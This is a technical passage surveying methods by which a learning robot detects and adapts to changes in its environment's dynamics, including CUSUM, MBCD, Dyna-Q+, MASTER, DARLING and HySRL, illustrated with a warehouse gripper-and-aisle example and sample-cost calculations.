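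A small change can also waste more steps in total than a large one. On the high shelf, each attempt takes three steps, and fetching a person is quicker once the success rate drops below 75%. If the rate falls from 80% to 70%, CUSUM takes about 245 attempts to detect it. In that time the robot moves about 170 boxes and loses 0.29 steps on each, for a total of almost 50. On the low shelf, the fall from 90% to 20% wastes about one step before the alarm.

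A fixed threshold also has a probability of raising a false alarm that approaches 1 the longer the robot works, as Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*. They let the threshold grow with the logarithm of the number of observations, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the robot works. If that level is 1%, one version of their rule detects the fall to 20% about 14 attempts after it happens if the gripper has already made a thousand attempts, and about 24 attempts after if it has made a million.

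### When the new dynamics are unknown

A robot seldom knows in advance how far a fault will lower its success rate. If it runs the test for a fall to 20% and the rate actually falls to 50%, detection takes about 24 attempts, compared with 14 for a test set for 50%. If the rate falls to 80%, the sum drops by 0.79 per attempt on average and keeps returning to zero, so the test raises an alarm only by chance. This version of the test responds reliably only to rates below 58%. Setting the test for too small a fall is a much less serious mistake. A test for a fall to 80% detects a fall to 20% after about 13 attempts, which is later than necessary but still quick, so it makes sense to set the test for the smallest change that matters.

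Other detectors estimate the new rate from the data. Huang and Veeravalli use a generalized likelihood ratio test. For every past moment k, the test splits the n observations at k and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one:

G = max over k of [ k d(m_before, m_all) + (n − k) d(m_after, m_all) ]

where the m's are averages over the two parts and the whole, and d(x, y) = (x − y)²/(2σ²), with σ a known bound on the noise. For outcomes that are either success or failure, σ can be ½. The robot needs no prior knowledge of either rate, only a period without change at the start. But this generality is expensive. If the gripper falls from 90% to 20% after a thousand attempts, their threshold for a 1% total false alarm probability delays the alarm by about 70 attempts, compared with 14 when both rates are known. The search over k also grows with the length of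 the record, so in their simulations they considered only the most recent 700 moments.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, came closer to the delay possible with full knowledge. Their detector computes a score for each constant success rate the gripper might have had all along and each possible starting point. The score grows when the data since that point fit the rate badly. The detector adds up each rate's scores over all starting points and raises an alarm once every rate's total is at least A. This guarantees an average of at least A observations before a false alarm.

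Saha and Ramdas tested their method on noisy measurements whose mean shifted after 500 observations, with A = 1,000. When the mean moved by one standard deviation, the average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 13.8 from the formula for known distributions and 28.5 for an earlier general-purpose detector. When it moved by two standard deviations, the delay was 5.2, compared with 3.5 from the formula. They also extend the method to changes in the transition probabilities of a two-state Markov chain, which is closer to a robot's transition model than a series of independent measurements. Their exact detectors keep considering every possible starting point, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of observations.

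No detector can reliably detect a change that comes very early. After a spill, the new data are consistent with a gripper that has always been bad. Only earlier successes rule this out, and an early change leaves few of them. Saha and Ramdas prove a limit on detection for any detector whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. For α = 0.001, if the gripper's success rate falls from 90% to 50% after only five attempts, the probability of detecting the change is at most 37%, however long the robot waits.

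When a robot moves continuously, it may be unable to calculate the probability of a particular next state. Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh (2025), in *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels*, replace the log-likelihood ratio with a quantity that neural networks can learn from pairs of consecutive states. In a simulated process with ten variables, their test raised the alarm 16 steps after the change. However, they trained one network on data from before the change and another on data from after it, so the method suits faults that have already been recorded, such as a known kind of motor failure.

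A simpler option is to compare a recent window of data with an older one. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical alternative for streaming data. The length of the window limits which changes the robot can detect. With 20 attempts per window, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% lowers the expected successes from 18 to 16, which is within the normal variation between windows.

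For agents without a transition model, *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) looks for changes in the sequence of states the agent visits. It first considers a deterministic policy. A robot given a stream of tasks would have to compare sequences from similar tasks, because a new delivery address also changes the route.

### Model-Based RL Context Detection

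Alegre and colleagues built CUSUM into a learning system called Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), which keeps a library of contexts, each with its own transition model and policy. Each model is an ensemble of neural networks, all trained to predict a mean and a variance for every state variable and for the reward. For each known context, MBCD keeps a running sum that measures how much better that context's model fits recent data than the current context's model does. When a context's sum crosses the threshold, MBCD switches to that context's model and policy.

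MBCD keeps one more sum for contexts the robot has never encountered. Their probabilities are unknown, so MBCD uses a stand-in whose prediction always misses by δ standard deviations, where δ is the smallest change worth detecting. In effect, this sum rises when the current model's typical error across all variables is larger than δ standard deviations. If this sum crosses the threshold before the others, MBCD adds a new context to the library.

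Alegre and colleagues mainly tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They disabled a joint or reversed its torque, added a headwind, or changed the target speed. MBCD detected the joint faults and the changes of target speed within a few steps. In each new context, it performed about as well as a method with a single model and policy, because both had to learn. When similar contexts returned, after about 160,000 steps, MBCD reused what it had stored and performed almost optimally, while the single-model method did not regain its earlier performance. In another test, after a training period, contexts changed every 25 steps, and MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle given every change immediately.

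The experiments also compared MBCD with meta-learning methods, which train on many contexts in advance so that they can adjust quickly to a new one. When random joints were disabled every 100 steps, MBCD earned more reward, though its results varied more. In a maze with changes unlike those in training, MBCD adapted after a short dip in performance, while the meta-learning methods performed poorly.

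MBCD did not treat the headwind as a new context. According to Alegre and colleagues, the wind barely changed the transitions, and one policy did well with and without it. Missing the change therefore saved the effort of learning a second model that the robot did not need.

The Half-Cheetah experiments used a threshold of 100, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. Such a high threshold was practical there because each step provides a lot of evidence, in the form of measurements of many positions and speeds. Each gripper attempt yields only one success or failure, so with the same threshold it would take about 73 attempts to detect a fall in the success rate to 20%, and 2,250 to detect a fall to 80%. The false alarm rate is also this low only if the model's probabilities are right. If a learned network underestimates its uncertainty, normal errors look like strong evidence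 of change.

### Models that are still learning, and slow change

A robot that is still learning makes prediction errors even when its environment has not changed. In each new context, MBCD therefore starts testing for a change only once the networks in its ensemble largely agree. Alegre and colleagues argue that some such warm-up period is unavoidable, since no method can cope if contexts change arbitrarily fast.

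Another remedy is to compare each error with a moving average of recent errors. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) uses this method in a detector that fired 200 to 1,000 frames after a sudden change in simulated gravity. The moving average follows the slow fall in error as the model learns. It will also tend to follow a slow rise in error caused by wear, which makes wear hard to detect, and Yang leaves gradual change to future work.

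CUSUM can detect wear if it keeps a fixed reference, but only late. Suppose the gripper's success rate declines from 90% to 70% over 10,000 attempts, and the robot tests for a fall to 80%. For the first 2,300 attempts or so, the sum still tends to fall because the outcomes fit a 90% success rate better than an 80% one. A robot could run two comparisons, one against recent errors to catch sudden faults and one against the success rate from the gripper's first month to catch wear.

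### Faults that disappear in an average

Suppose a damaged shelf at one of 20 locations cuts the success rate there from 90% to 20%, and the robot uses every location equally often. The overall success rate falls only to 86.5%, so a single test on all attempts takes about 1,100 attempts to detect the change. A separate test for each location detects it after five attempts at the damaged shelf, or about 100 attempts in all. But if oil on the gripper affects every location, the single test detects the change after five attempts, while the separate tests need more than 60 attempts before any of them can detect it. *DARLING* (2026) uses the finest possible division, with a separate detector for every combination of state, action and next state.

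When a neural model predicts many variables at once, averaging their errors can also hide a fault in one of them. If a robot has 20 variables with similar normal errors and the error in one triples, the average error rises by only 10%. MBCD's test for new contexts has the same weakness. With 18 variables and δ = 2, the error in a single faulty variable must exceed seven standard deviations before the sum starts to rise. *ε-WM* (2026) avoids the averaging by also reporting errors for each part of the robot, such as the angle and angular velocity of one joint.

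Testing each variable separately creates more opportunities for false alarms, because every step updates every test. A higher threshold corrects for this. With 50 variables, each test needs a false alarm rate of 0.00002 to keep the overall rate at 0.001, which raises the threshold from 6.9 to 10.8 and lengthens delays by a bit more than half. The extra delay is worth accepting if the alternative is to miss a faulty joint among 49 healthy ones.

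An average can still be the better trigger when a disturbance affects the whole prediction. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared alarm signals on 700 normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed recordings from a simulated pushing task. Root-mean-square prediction error reached an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.957 for the maximum of several signals. AUC is the probability that a disturbed recording scores higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The paper recommends logging the separate signals alongside the alarm, because a combined score hides the kind of inconsistency that caused it.

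### A test without a threshold

CUSUM and its relatives need someone to choose a threshold, and often a minimum size of change as well. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, remove both choices for agents that use DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. They have the world model estimate the current latent state from four sets of information: history and the current image, history alone, the image alone, and neither. They then check whether

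D(both ‖ history) ≤ D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is the surprise, meaning how far the new image moves the estimate away from what history predicted. The right side measures how much closer the image alone comes to the full estimate than no information does. In a familiar environment, history predicts well, so the surprise is small and the inequality holds. After a change, the history-based prediction fails and the surprise grows. The image may also become harder to interpret, which lowers the right side. The detector raises an alarm as soon as the inequality fails.

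Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal versions of MiniGrid (a grid world), four Atari games and four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite. They then ran 300 episodes in each of many altered versions, without further training. The false alarm rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. For an earlier method that runs CUSUM on each feature of the observation, it averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the robots. The delays varied widely with the kind of change:

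| Environment and change | Average delay (steps) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| MiniGrid: actions swapped | 0.01 or less | 0.99 |
| Seaquest: altered gravity | 45.8 | 0.95 |
| Walker robot: higher friction | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Walker robot: lower friction | 17.3 | 0.96 |
| Quadruped robot: lower damping | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped robot: higher damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

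The test detects a change almost instantly when a single image or movement contradicts the model. When the quadruped's damping changes, however, it distinguishes changed steps from normal ones no better than chance. These agents saw only images, and no single image shows damping. The test also evaluates each step separately, so it cannot accumulate weak evidence as CUSUM does. This is a serious gap for robots, because wear and changes in friction or damping are among the changes they are most likely to face.

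The CUSUM-based method was sometimes faster, for example on damping in a pole-balancing task, but its false alarm rate there was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises alarms so often will seem fast even if it isn't responding to the change. The new test also depends on the design of the world model. With a transformer-based model, the average delays on three changes to Freeway were between 3 and 13 steps, whereas with DreamerV2 the test detected all three almost immediately. The test does not work with diffusion models that generate images directly, without latent states.

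A detector based on failed predictions can also flag unfamiliar situations as changes. In one MiniGrid experiment, the agent had almost always approached a door from the same side during training. The detector then raised false alarms when the agent saw the door from the other side, although nothing had changed, because the training data included so few of those views. Accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 when Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides.

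### What an alarm leaves open

CUSUM gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, usually taken as the last moment at which the sum was zero. The robot can then treat data from before that moment with caution. An alarm does not necessarily mean that the dynamics have changed. MBCD predicts rewards together with states, so a new target speed triggers it as readily as a broken joint. Zollicoffer and colleagues' test responded immediately when only the colour of the cars in Freeway changed. A single alarm also does not show whether the problem will last, since a brief bump can produce the same error as permanent damage.

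The fault may also lie in a sensor. Suppose the gripper still holds the box 90% of the time, but its contact sensor now misses seven of every nine boxes held. The recorded success rate is 20%, as it was after the oil spill, so CUSUM again raises an alarm after five attempts. If the robot then updates its model of the gripper, it will start fetching people for boxes it is already holding. An independent measurement, such as a camera image or the load on the arm, would distinguish the two cases, but more readings from the same sensor would not.

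Even when the change is physical, the part with the largest prediction error may not be the one that changed. In a demonstration in *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (2025), the prediction errors of individual joints correctly identified the source of a minor fault but misidentified the source of a major one. One likely reason is that a severe fault in one joint disturbs the movement of the others. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tries to narrow down the cause by estimating the robot's modelled parameters, such as its motor characteristics, to detect changes in them. It also uses the prediction error as evidence of disturbances that the model leaves out, such as unexpected contacts.

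In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) detect and locate a fault in one stage and estimate the remaining strength in another, because identifying the weakened motor doesn't show how much force it can still produce. They also assume that at most one part has changed, but a robot that has just fallen down a ramp may have damaged several.

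## Finding changes the robot's own plans never reveal

CUSUM and the other detectors can only test predictions about actions the robot takes. Suppose a pallet blocked aisle 7 when the robot learned its model, so the robot always drives around it. If someone later removes the pallet, the model's entry for aisle 7 is out of date, but no prediction fails, because the robot never drives there. The robot could predict every step correctly for years while taking a longer route than necessary.

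A pallet that appears on the robot's usual route causes a prediction to fail on the next delivery. The robot therefore tends to notice changes that make its current plan worse, but it can miss changes that make a different plan better for as long as its outdated model keeps it away from them.

### Blocked paths and new shortcuts

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested both cases in small grid mazes. The agent, Dyna-Q, makes a Q-learning update after each real step, then ten more on transitions that its learned model generates. In the first maze, the agent had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal. Sutton then blocked that path and opened a longer one, which Dyna-Q reliably found after about 800 steps. In the second maze, only a long path existed for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shortcut without blocking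 the long path, and Dyna-Q kept using the long path.

The more the agent planned, the less likely it was to discover the shortcut, because its model contained no shortcut. This explanation comes from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook account of the experiment, reproduced in *Worksheet 9* (2019) from the university course CMPUT 397. Occasional random actions are also not enough to find the shortcut. An agent that picks one of four directions at random on one step in ten takes a particular step that its plan doesn't call for with probability 1/40. If reaching the shortcut requires five such steps in a row, the chance of taking them all is about one in 100 million.

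A variant called Dyna-Q+ gives the agent a reason to go and look. In every update, it replaces the reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + κ √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last tried action a in state s, and κ is a small constant. The bonus also enters the simulated updates, so it raises the value of every step that leads towards the untested action. The agent can therefore plan a whole trip to a distant part of the maze in order to test it. Dyna-Q+ was the only agent to find the shortcut. In exchange, it earned slightly less reward during the first 3,000 steps, and Sutton notes that in a world that never changes it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q.

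In the warehouse, κ would determine how often the robot retries a gripper it has stopped using. Suppose oil has cut the gripper's success rate to 20%, so the robot fetches a person for every lift, which takes four steps. Trying the gripper once first would take 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 steps on average, or 0.2 more. Ignoring discounting, the robot will try the gripper again once the bonus exceeds 0.2. This happens 400 steps after the last attempt if κ = 0.01, and 40,000 steps after it if κ = 0.001.

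κ is therefore a guess about how fast the world changes. Sutton suggests learning it from experience. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski instead derive bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compare the result with Dyna on mazes with moveable barriers. Their bonuses are approximations because computing the ideal balance between testing a model and using it is generally intractable.

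### How often to test

A robot can test a passage in one visit, but it needs several attempts to test whether its gripper has improved. A CUSUM test with a false alarm rate of 0.001 needs about six attempts to detect a rise in the gripper's success rate from 20% to 90%. Until the robot has made those attempts, it wastes about 2.9 steps on every lift by fetching a person instead of using the gripper.

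Suppose someone cleans the gripper once every L lifts, and the robot tests it on a fraction p of lifts. The total cost per cleaning is roughly

0.2 p L + 6 × 2.9 / p

The first term is the number of steps spent on tests, and the second is the number lost to the delay. For L = 10,000, the total is lowest, at around 370 steps, when the robot tests on about 9% of lifts. A robot that never tested the gripper could lose 29,000 steps.

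At the best p, the loss is proportional to √L. Over T lifts with N cleanings, L is T/N, so the total loss is proportional to N √(T/N) = √(NT). The same square root appears in the theory below.

The robot has to know L to choose the best p. If it expects a cleaning every 100 lifts when the true interval is 10,000, it will test on 93% of lifts and lose about five times as much as necessary. Theorists call a method prior-free if it needs no advance information about how often or how much the world changes.

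### MASTER

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, introduced MASTER, the best-known prior-free method. It takes a learner designed for a fixed world and adds tests that decide when to restart it. They prove that dynamic regret over T rounds with L unchanging segments grows no faster than √(LT), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. No method can do better in general, even if it knows L.

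The starting point is to split the regret into two sums:

Σ (f* − f̃) + Σ (f̃ − R)

Here f* is the best reward achievable in a round, f̃ is the learner's optimistic estimate of it, and R is the reward the learner receives. The learner can compute the second sum, which grows when a familiar path becomes blocked. The first sum grows when a shortcut opens, but the learner cannot compute it because f* is unknown.

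MASTER looks for shortcuts by starting fresh copies of the learner at random times. A fresh copy has no outdated beliefs, so it explores everything again. MASTER works in blocks that double in length and divides each block into intervals of many lengths. A block of 1,024 rounds, for example, has 64 intervals of 16 rounds, and each typically gets a fresh copy with probability √(16/1,024) = 1/8. When several copies overlap, the one with the shortest interval acts and the others pause.

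Test 1 raises an alarm if a copy earns much more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which suggests that something has improved. Test 2 raises an alarm if rewards are far below the estimates. After either alarm, MASTER discards everything and starts again.

The difficulty is how much "much more" means. In Test 1, the margin for a copy that runs for t rounds is at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √t

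where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no copy can beat an estimate by more than 1, and the test cannot trigger while the margin is larger than that. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that both tests can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion. At ten seconds per step, that is almost 400 years. For a choice between just two options, T must be at least 143 billion. Test 2 has a margin one third as large, so by the same formulas it might trigger from about 80 million steps, but Test 1 is the one that finds shortcuts.

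With its tests inactive, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulated bandit problems, where methods with standard change detectors consistently collected more reward. They also calculate that MASTER's regret bound exceeds T, the largest regret possible over T steps, until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. The bound correctly describes how regret grows in the long run, but it gives no useful guarantee for a robot that takes fewer steps than that.

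In *DARLING*, the same three researchers also reported an error in the proof of the bound. MASTER uses independent coin flips to decide which intervals get a fresh copy. One lemma needs the probability that a copy starts at a particular moment, given that no alarm has ended the block by then, but Wei and Luo use the original coin-flip probability. The three researchers object that alarms depend on which copies have run, so the condition changes the probability and the flips are no longer independent. They doubt the proof can be easily repaired and conclude that the bound lacks a valid one.

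This may overstate the flaw in the proof. Whether a block has lasted until a given moment depends only on copies that started earlier, and the next flip is independent of those, so the flip's probability should stay the same. However, the lemma also has a condition on the current estimate that needs more care. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still treats the published proof as invalid, but three of its four authors also wrote *DARLING*, so this is not independent confirmation. The problem with the margins remains even if the proof can be repaired.

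### DARLING

The three researchers instead propose DARLING, which also wraps around an existing learner but tests the environment directly. It divides time into episodes of H steps. In most episodes, the learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which it picks every action uniformly at random. The data from these probing episodes go only to the change detectors.

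For each state, action and step of the episode, DARLING keeps a history of the rewards it received and a separate history for each possible next state. If a probe leads to state s′, DARLING adds a 1 to the history for s′ and a 0 to the histories for the other possible next states, so the average of each next-state history estimates one transition probability. A generalized likelihood ratio test checks every reward and next-state history for a shift in its average. If it detects a shift in any of them, DARLING resets the learner and all histories at the end of the episode.

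The number of tests grows quickly. The 420-state warehouse has 8,820 state-action pairs, so with ten steps per episode there would be 88,200 reward histories and about 37 million transition histories. DARLING keeps separate histories for each step because its theory allows the dynamics to differ from step to step. If a gripper works the same way at every step, this divides the evidence among ten histories for no benefit.

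DARLING is prior-free because it sets the probing frequency from the number of alarms so far. After k − 1 restarts, the fraction of probing episodes is

α = √(kSAH) / (2 √T log² T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of episodes. The more changes DARLING detects, the more often it probes.

*DARLING* also proves a limit on what any method can achieve. For every algorithm, there is an environment with N changes in which its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

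√(SAH³NT)

In the proof, an agent walks down a branching tree and, at the end, takes an action that leads to a good or a bad final state. One known choice reaches the good state with probability slightly above one half. In some segments, another combination of place, action and moment is slightly better, and the proof makes this the combination the algorithm tries least often. There are about S × A × H possible combinations, and missing the better one loses up to about H in reward per episode, which is why H appears to the third power. The unavoidable loss doubles when there are four times as many changes.

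With a near-optimal learner, DARLING matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. The bound claimed for MASTER is H times larger. However, the limit is not very informative for short runs, because, ignoring constants, √(SAH³NT) is smaller than the largest possible loss, HT, only when T exceeds SAHN. In the warehouse with ten-step episodes and ten changes, reaching that threshold takes 882,000 episodes, or almost three years at ten seconds per step.

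### What DARLING assumes

DARLING's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first, reachability, is that at every step of an episode, random actions reach every state with at least some fixed probability p. This cannot hold early in a warehouse episode, because the robot cannot move a box to another shelf in one or two actions. The assumption makes sense only for states the robot could have reached by that step, and even for those p may be tiny.

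The second assumption, separability, is that changes are far enough apart to detect one and collect fresh data before the next. The time needed depends on p, because collecting n samples of one action in one state takes roughly An/(pα) episodes. At best, random actions reach all 420 states equally often, so p is 1/420. With 21 actions and one probing episode in 100, ten samples would then take about nine million episodes. This makes the assumption very demanding if the method has to monitor every state and action separately.

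### How DARLING performed

The experiments covered ten simulated benchmarks, each with 50,000 episodes and an average of up to 659 changes. Five had small tables of states, such as rooms in a grid, and five had linear structure, where a few features determine all rewards and transitions. DARLING earned the most reward in every test with abrupt changes, even against methods that knew how often changes would occur. It also performed well under gradual change. The experiments violated the theoretical assumptions in almost all cases, so the results suggest the method can work when those assumptions don't hold.

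But the published settings make it unclear what the probes contributed. One benchmark is a "combination lock", where the agent must choose the right action at each of five steps. With S = 10, A = 2 and natural logarithms, the formula gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole experiment. Each history gains at most one entry per probing episode, so it gains at most ten. With the stated threshold, the detector needs at least 14 entries to trigger, even if the data change as sharply as possible. Taken literally, these settings make an alarm impossible, the same fault the researchers found in MASTER.

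The calculation gives a similar result for DeepSea, the only one of the five small-table benchmarks in which abrupt changes affect transitions. DeepSea would have 11 probing episodes. Either the experiments used different settings, or DARLING's advantage there came from its underlying learner. Running that learner without probes would settle the question, but the baselines do not include such a version.

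The abrupt changes in these five benchmarks are also ones an agent can notice without probing. In the combination lock, two endpoints give rewards of 1 and 0.25, and each change swaps the rewards, so an agent at the better endpoint sees its reward fall. In the other four as well, the old best plan becomes worse when a new one becomes better. None of the five includes a change like the one in Sutton's shortcut maze, where the old path stayed as good as before.

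### When normal operation is enough

Some control problems need no routine probing. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a controller that keeps a measured output close to zero despite random disturbances. An ideal controller cancels everything predictable, so the output contains only the disturbance. If the system changes and the old controller no longer suits it, the output fluctuates more than the disturbance alone would cause. The method raises an alarm when the average squared output rises too far above the known variance of the disturbance. It makes exploratory movements, always within fixed limits, only at the start and after an alarm.

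With C changes, the regret grows in proportion to (C + 1) log T. This rate requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. In bandit problems, by contrast, an option can change unnoticed while it is not being selected, and regret of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case, even with very few changes.

The difference is that the best achievable result is known for this controller. If its output already matches the disturbance, no improvement is possible. A change that leaves the old controller ideal goes unnoticed, but missing it does not harm performance.

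A delivery robot can use the straight-line distance between two shelves to work out the most that an undiscovered shortcut could save. If its current route is only two metres longer than the straight line, no shortcut can save more than two metres. If the route is 60 metres longer, a trip to check aisle 7 for a shortcut may be worthwhile.

### The price of probing

Uniformly random actions are a poor way to test a physical robot. In the warehouse, a robot acting at random attempts a lift in the same place as the box only about once in 400 steps. Six attempts would take roughly 2,400 steps, or nearly seven hours at ten seconds per step. A robot that drives to the box and repeatedly picks it up and puts it down needs 12 steps, or two minutes. The method of Karia and colleagues also directs its exploration, but towards parts of the model that observations have contradicted, and a hidden shortcut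 has not yet led to any such observation.

Probing also causes wear. At the earlier example's rate of 0.002 percentage points per lift, 500 test lifts lower the gripper's success rate by one point. Random actions can be dangerous. A robot that picks actions uniformly at random is as likely to try to put down a glass box as a cardboard one, and it may drive down an aisle while someone is working there.

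A robot can often check for changes with far fewer tests than there are state-action pairs. For bandit problems, Gerogiannis and colleagues test only a "covering set", a small group of actions chosen so that any relevant change affects at least one of them. If the agent picks K of d items at a time and sees the result for each, d/K choices (rounded up) can cover them all. In the warehouse, one lift tests the gripper for all 20 locations, but a faulty shelf or a blocked aisle needs its own test. Gerogiannis and colleagues also let a learning rule choose which actions to test, which detected changes sooner than testing them in a fixed order.

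The timing of tests matters too. In *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, Li and Hsieh (2026) reduce exploration over time, so less reward is lost to it, and they don't need to know the number of changes in advance. A warehouse robot could also wait to test until it has no deliveries, or check a parallel aisle on an empty return trip, which would only add distance.

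Before testing anything, the robot can use its planner to check, without moving, whether the result could matter. It replans its usual deliveries as if aisle 7 were clear. If none of them becomes shorter, it can skip the test until its tasks change.

Some tests can be nearly harmless. A camera at the end of an aisle can show whether a pallet is still there, and a soft dummy box can reveal an oily gripper without risk to the stock. But a test may be harmless because it avoids the conditions in which the fault matters. A gripper that holds a light dummy may still drop a heavy crate, and a robot that brakes well at walking pace may skid at full speed. Testing for those faults can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent, so the robot also needs firm limits on what it may try.

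## What updating costs compared with starting over

After a change, the robot needs new data to correct its transition model, and it must take a real action to collect each data point. It then has to recompute its plan from the corrected model, which takes only processor time. "Starting over" can mean discarding the data, the plan or both, and the best choice for one may be wrong for the other. MASTER and DARLING discard both after every alarm.

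In the 420-state warehouse, processor time hardly matters. Computing a 20-step plan from scratch, working backwards from the last step, takes about 74 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. A single lift takes ten seconds, so the robot can recompute its whole plan after every change, and only the data are worth saving. But with ten boxes instead of one, the warehouse has about 300 trillion states, far too many for a robot's computer to go through after each change.

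### Old data without knowledge of the change

Qu and colleagues ask how much a record from before the change can save. The robot must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, in tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With S states and A actions, the best methods that start from scratch need on the order of

H³SA / ε²

samples, where a sample is one real step. Suppose the robot also has an old record and knows that no transition distribution has moved by more than α in total variation distance. Qu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the old record saves at most a constant factor.

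This holds even for very small α, because the theorem covers every α from 48ε/H² to 1 when ε is at most 1/48. With H = 20 and ε = 1/48, the lower limit is 0.0025. So even a guarantee that no probability has moved by more than 0.25 percentage points does not reduce the order of the worst-case bound.

The old model would still give the robot a good first plan in that case, because small errors in the model cause limited errors in value. Improving that plan to within ε of the best is harder. Small shifts add up over many steps, so the robot has to find out which state-action pairs have changed. Telling apart two success rates that differ by d takes on the order of 1/d² attempts, and when d is very small, that is as many as learning the rates from scratch.

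### Locating the change, then relearning it

Updating compares more favorably with starting over if the robot knows that changes are large when they occur. For their two-stage method, HySRL, Qu and colleagues assume that shifts are β-separable, meaning none is smaller than β, and that for every state-action pair, some policy reaches it at some step of the task with probability at least σ.

In the first stage, the robot ignores rewards and goes wherever its estimates of the new dynamics are most uncertain, until every estimate is within β/4 of the truth. It then compares these estimates with those from the old record and marks a state-action pair as changed if its two estimates differ by more than β/2. This coarse comparison is enough because there are no small shifts. In the second stage, the robot looks for a good policy, using the old record for unmarked pairs and collecting new data for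 marked ones.

If B is the shifted region and |B| the number of pairs in it, the whole procedure needs on the order of

H³|B| / ε² + H²S²A / (σβ)²

samples. The first term is the cost of relearning the changed pairs, at H³/ε² each, the same price per pair as starting from scratch. The second is the cost of locating them. There are SA pairs to check, and each has up to S possible next states, which is where S²A comes from. Small shifts take more samples to recognise, hence the β. The σ is there because the first stage controls the expected error along a whole route. A pair that the robot reaches with probability σ contributes only σ times its own error to that total, so the total must fall to about σβ before the robot can trust its estimate for the pair.

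The theorem also requires on the order of H³/ε² + S/β² old samples for every pair. In total, that is at least as many samples as learning from scratch would take, so a robot can save this much only if it learned the old environment to the same standard. Any pair with too few old samples, such as lifting a kind of box the robot has rarely handled, is treated as changed even if it is not.

### The break-even point

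The example is a small world with 16 states, 4 actions, tasks of 20 steps and ε = 0.1. Six of its 64 state-action pairs have changed. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| | Locating the change | Relearning | Total samples | Time at ten seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting over | none | 51.2 million | 51.2 million | 16 years |
| Updating, σβ = 0.2 | 10.2 million | 4.8 million | 15.0 million | 5 years |
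| Updating, σβ = 0.094 | 46.4 million | 4.8 million | 51.2 million | 16 years |
| Updating, σβ = 0.05 | 163.8 million | 4.8 million | 168.6 million | 53 years |

Relearning six pairs always costs 4.8 million samples, less than a tenth of the cost of starting over. The total depends almost entirely on how hard the six are to find. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even point:

σβ = ε √( S²A / (H(SA − |B|)) ) ≈ 0.094

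If every pair is easy to reach (σ = 0.9), updating is better than starting over as long as the changed probabilities have shifted by at least 0.104. If some pairs can be reached only one time in five, the shift has to be at least 0.47.

The robot cannot use this formula directly, because it does not know |B| until it has used samples to locate the change. HySRL uses a simpler rule and ignores the old record if σβ ≤ ε√(S/H), which is 0.089 here. At that threshold, locating the change alone takes as many samples as starting over. HySRL can still make the worse choice when a change is widespread. If half of the 64 pairs have changed and σβ = 0.1, it keeps the old record and needs about 67 million samples, 30% more than starting over. Ignoring constants, HySRL never needs more than twice as many samples as starting over.

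The comparison also depends on the required accuracy, ε. Halving ε quadruples the samples needed to relearn a pair but doesn't affect the number needed to locate the change. At ε = 0.05, starting over takes 205 million samples and updating with σβ = 0.05 takes 183 million, so the old record becomes useful again.

Updating is less favourable in larger worlds because the data needed to locate the change grows with S², while the data needed to start over grows only with S. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, HySRL's rule discards the old record in any world with 2,000 states or more, even if every changed pair has moved as far as possible and is certain to be reachable. The one-box warehouse is below this limit, but the two-box version, with 8,800 states, is well above it.

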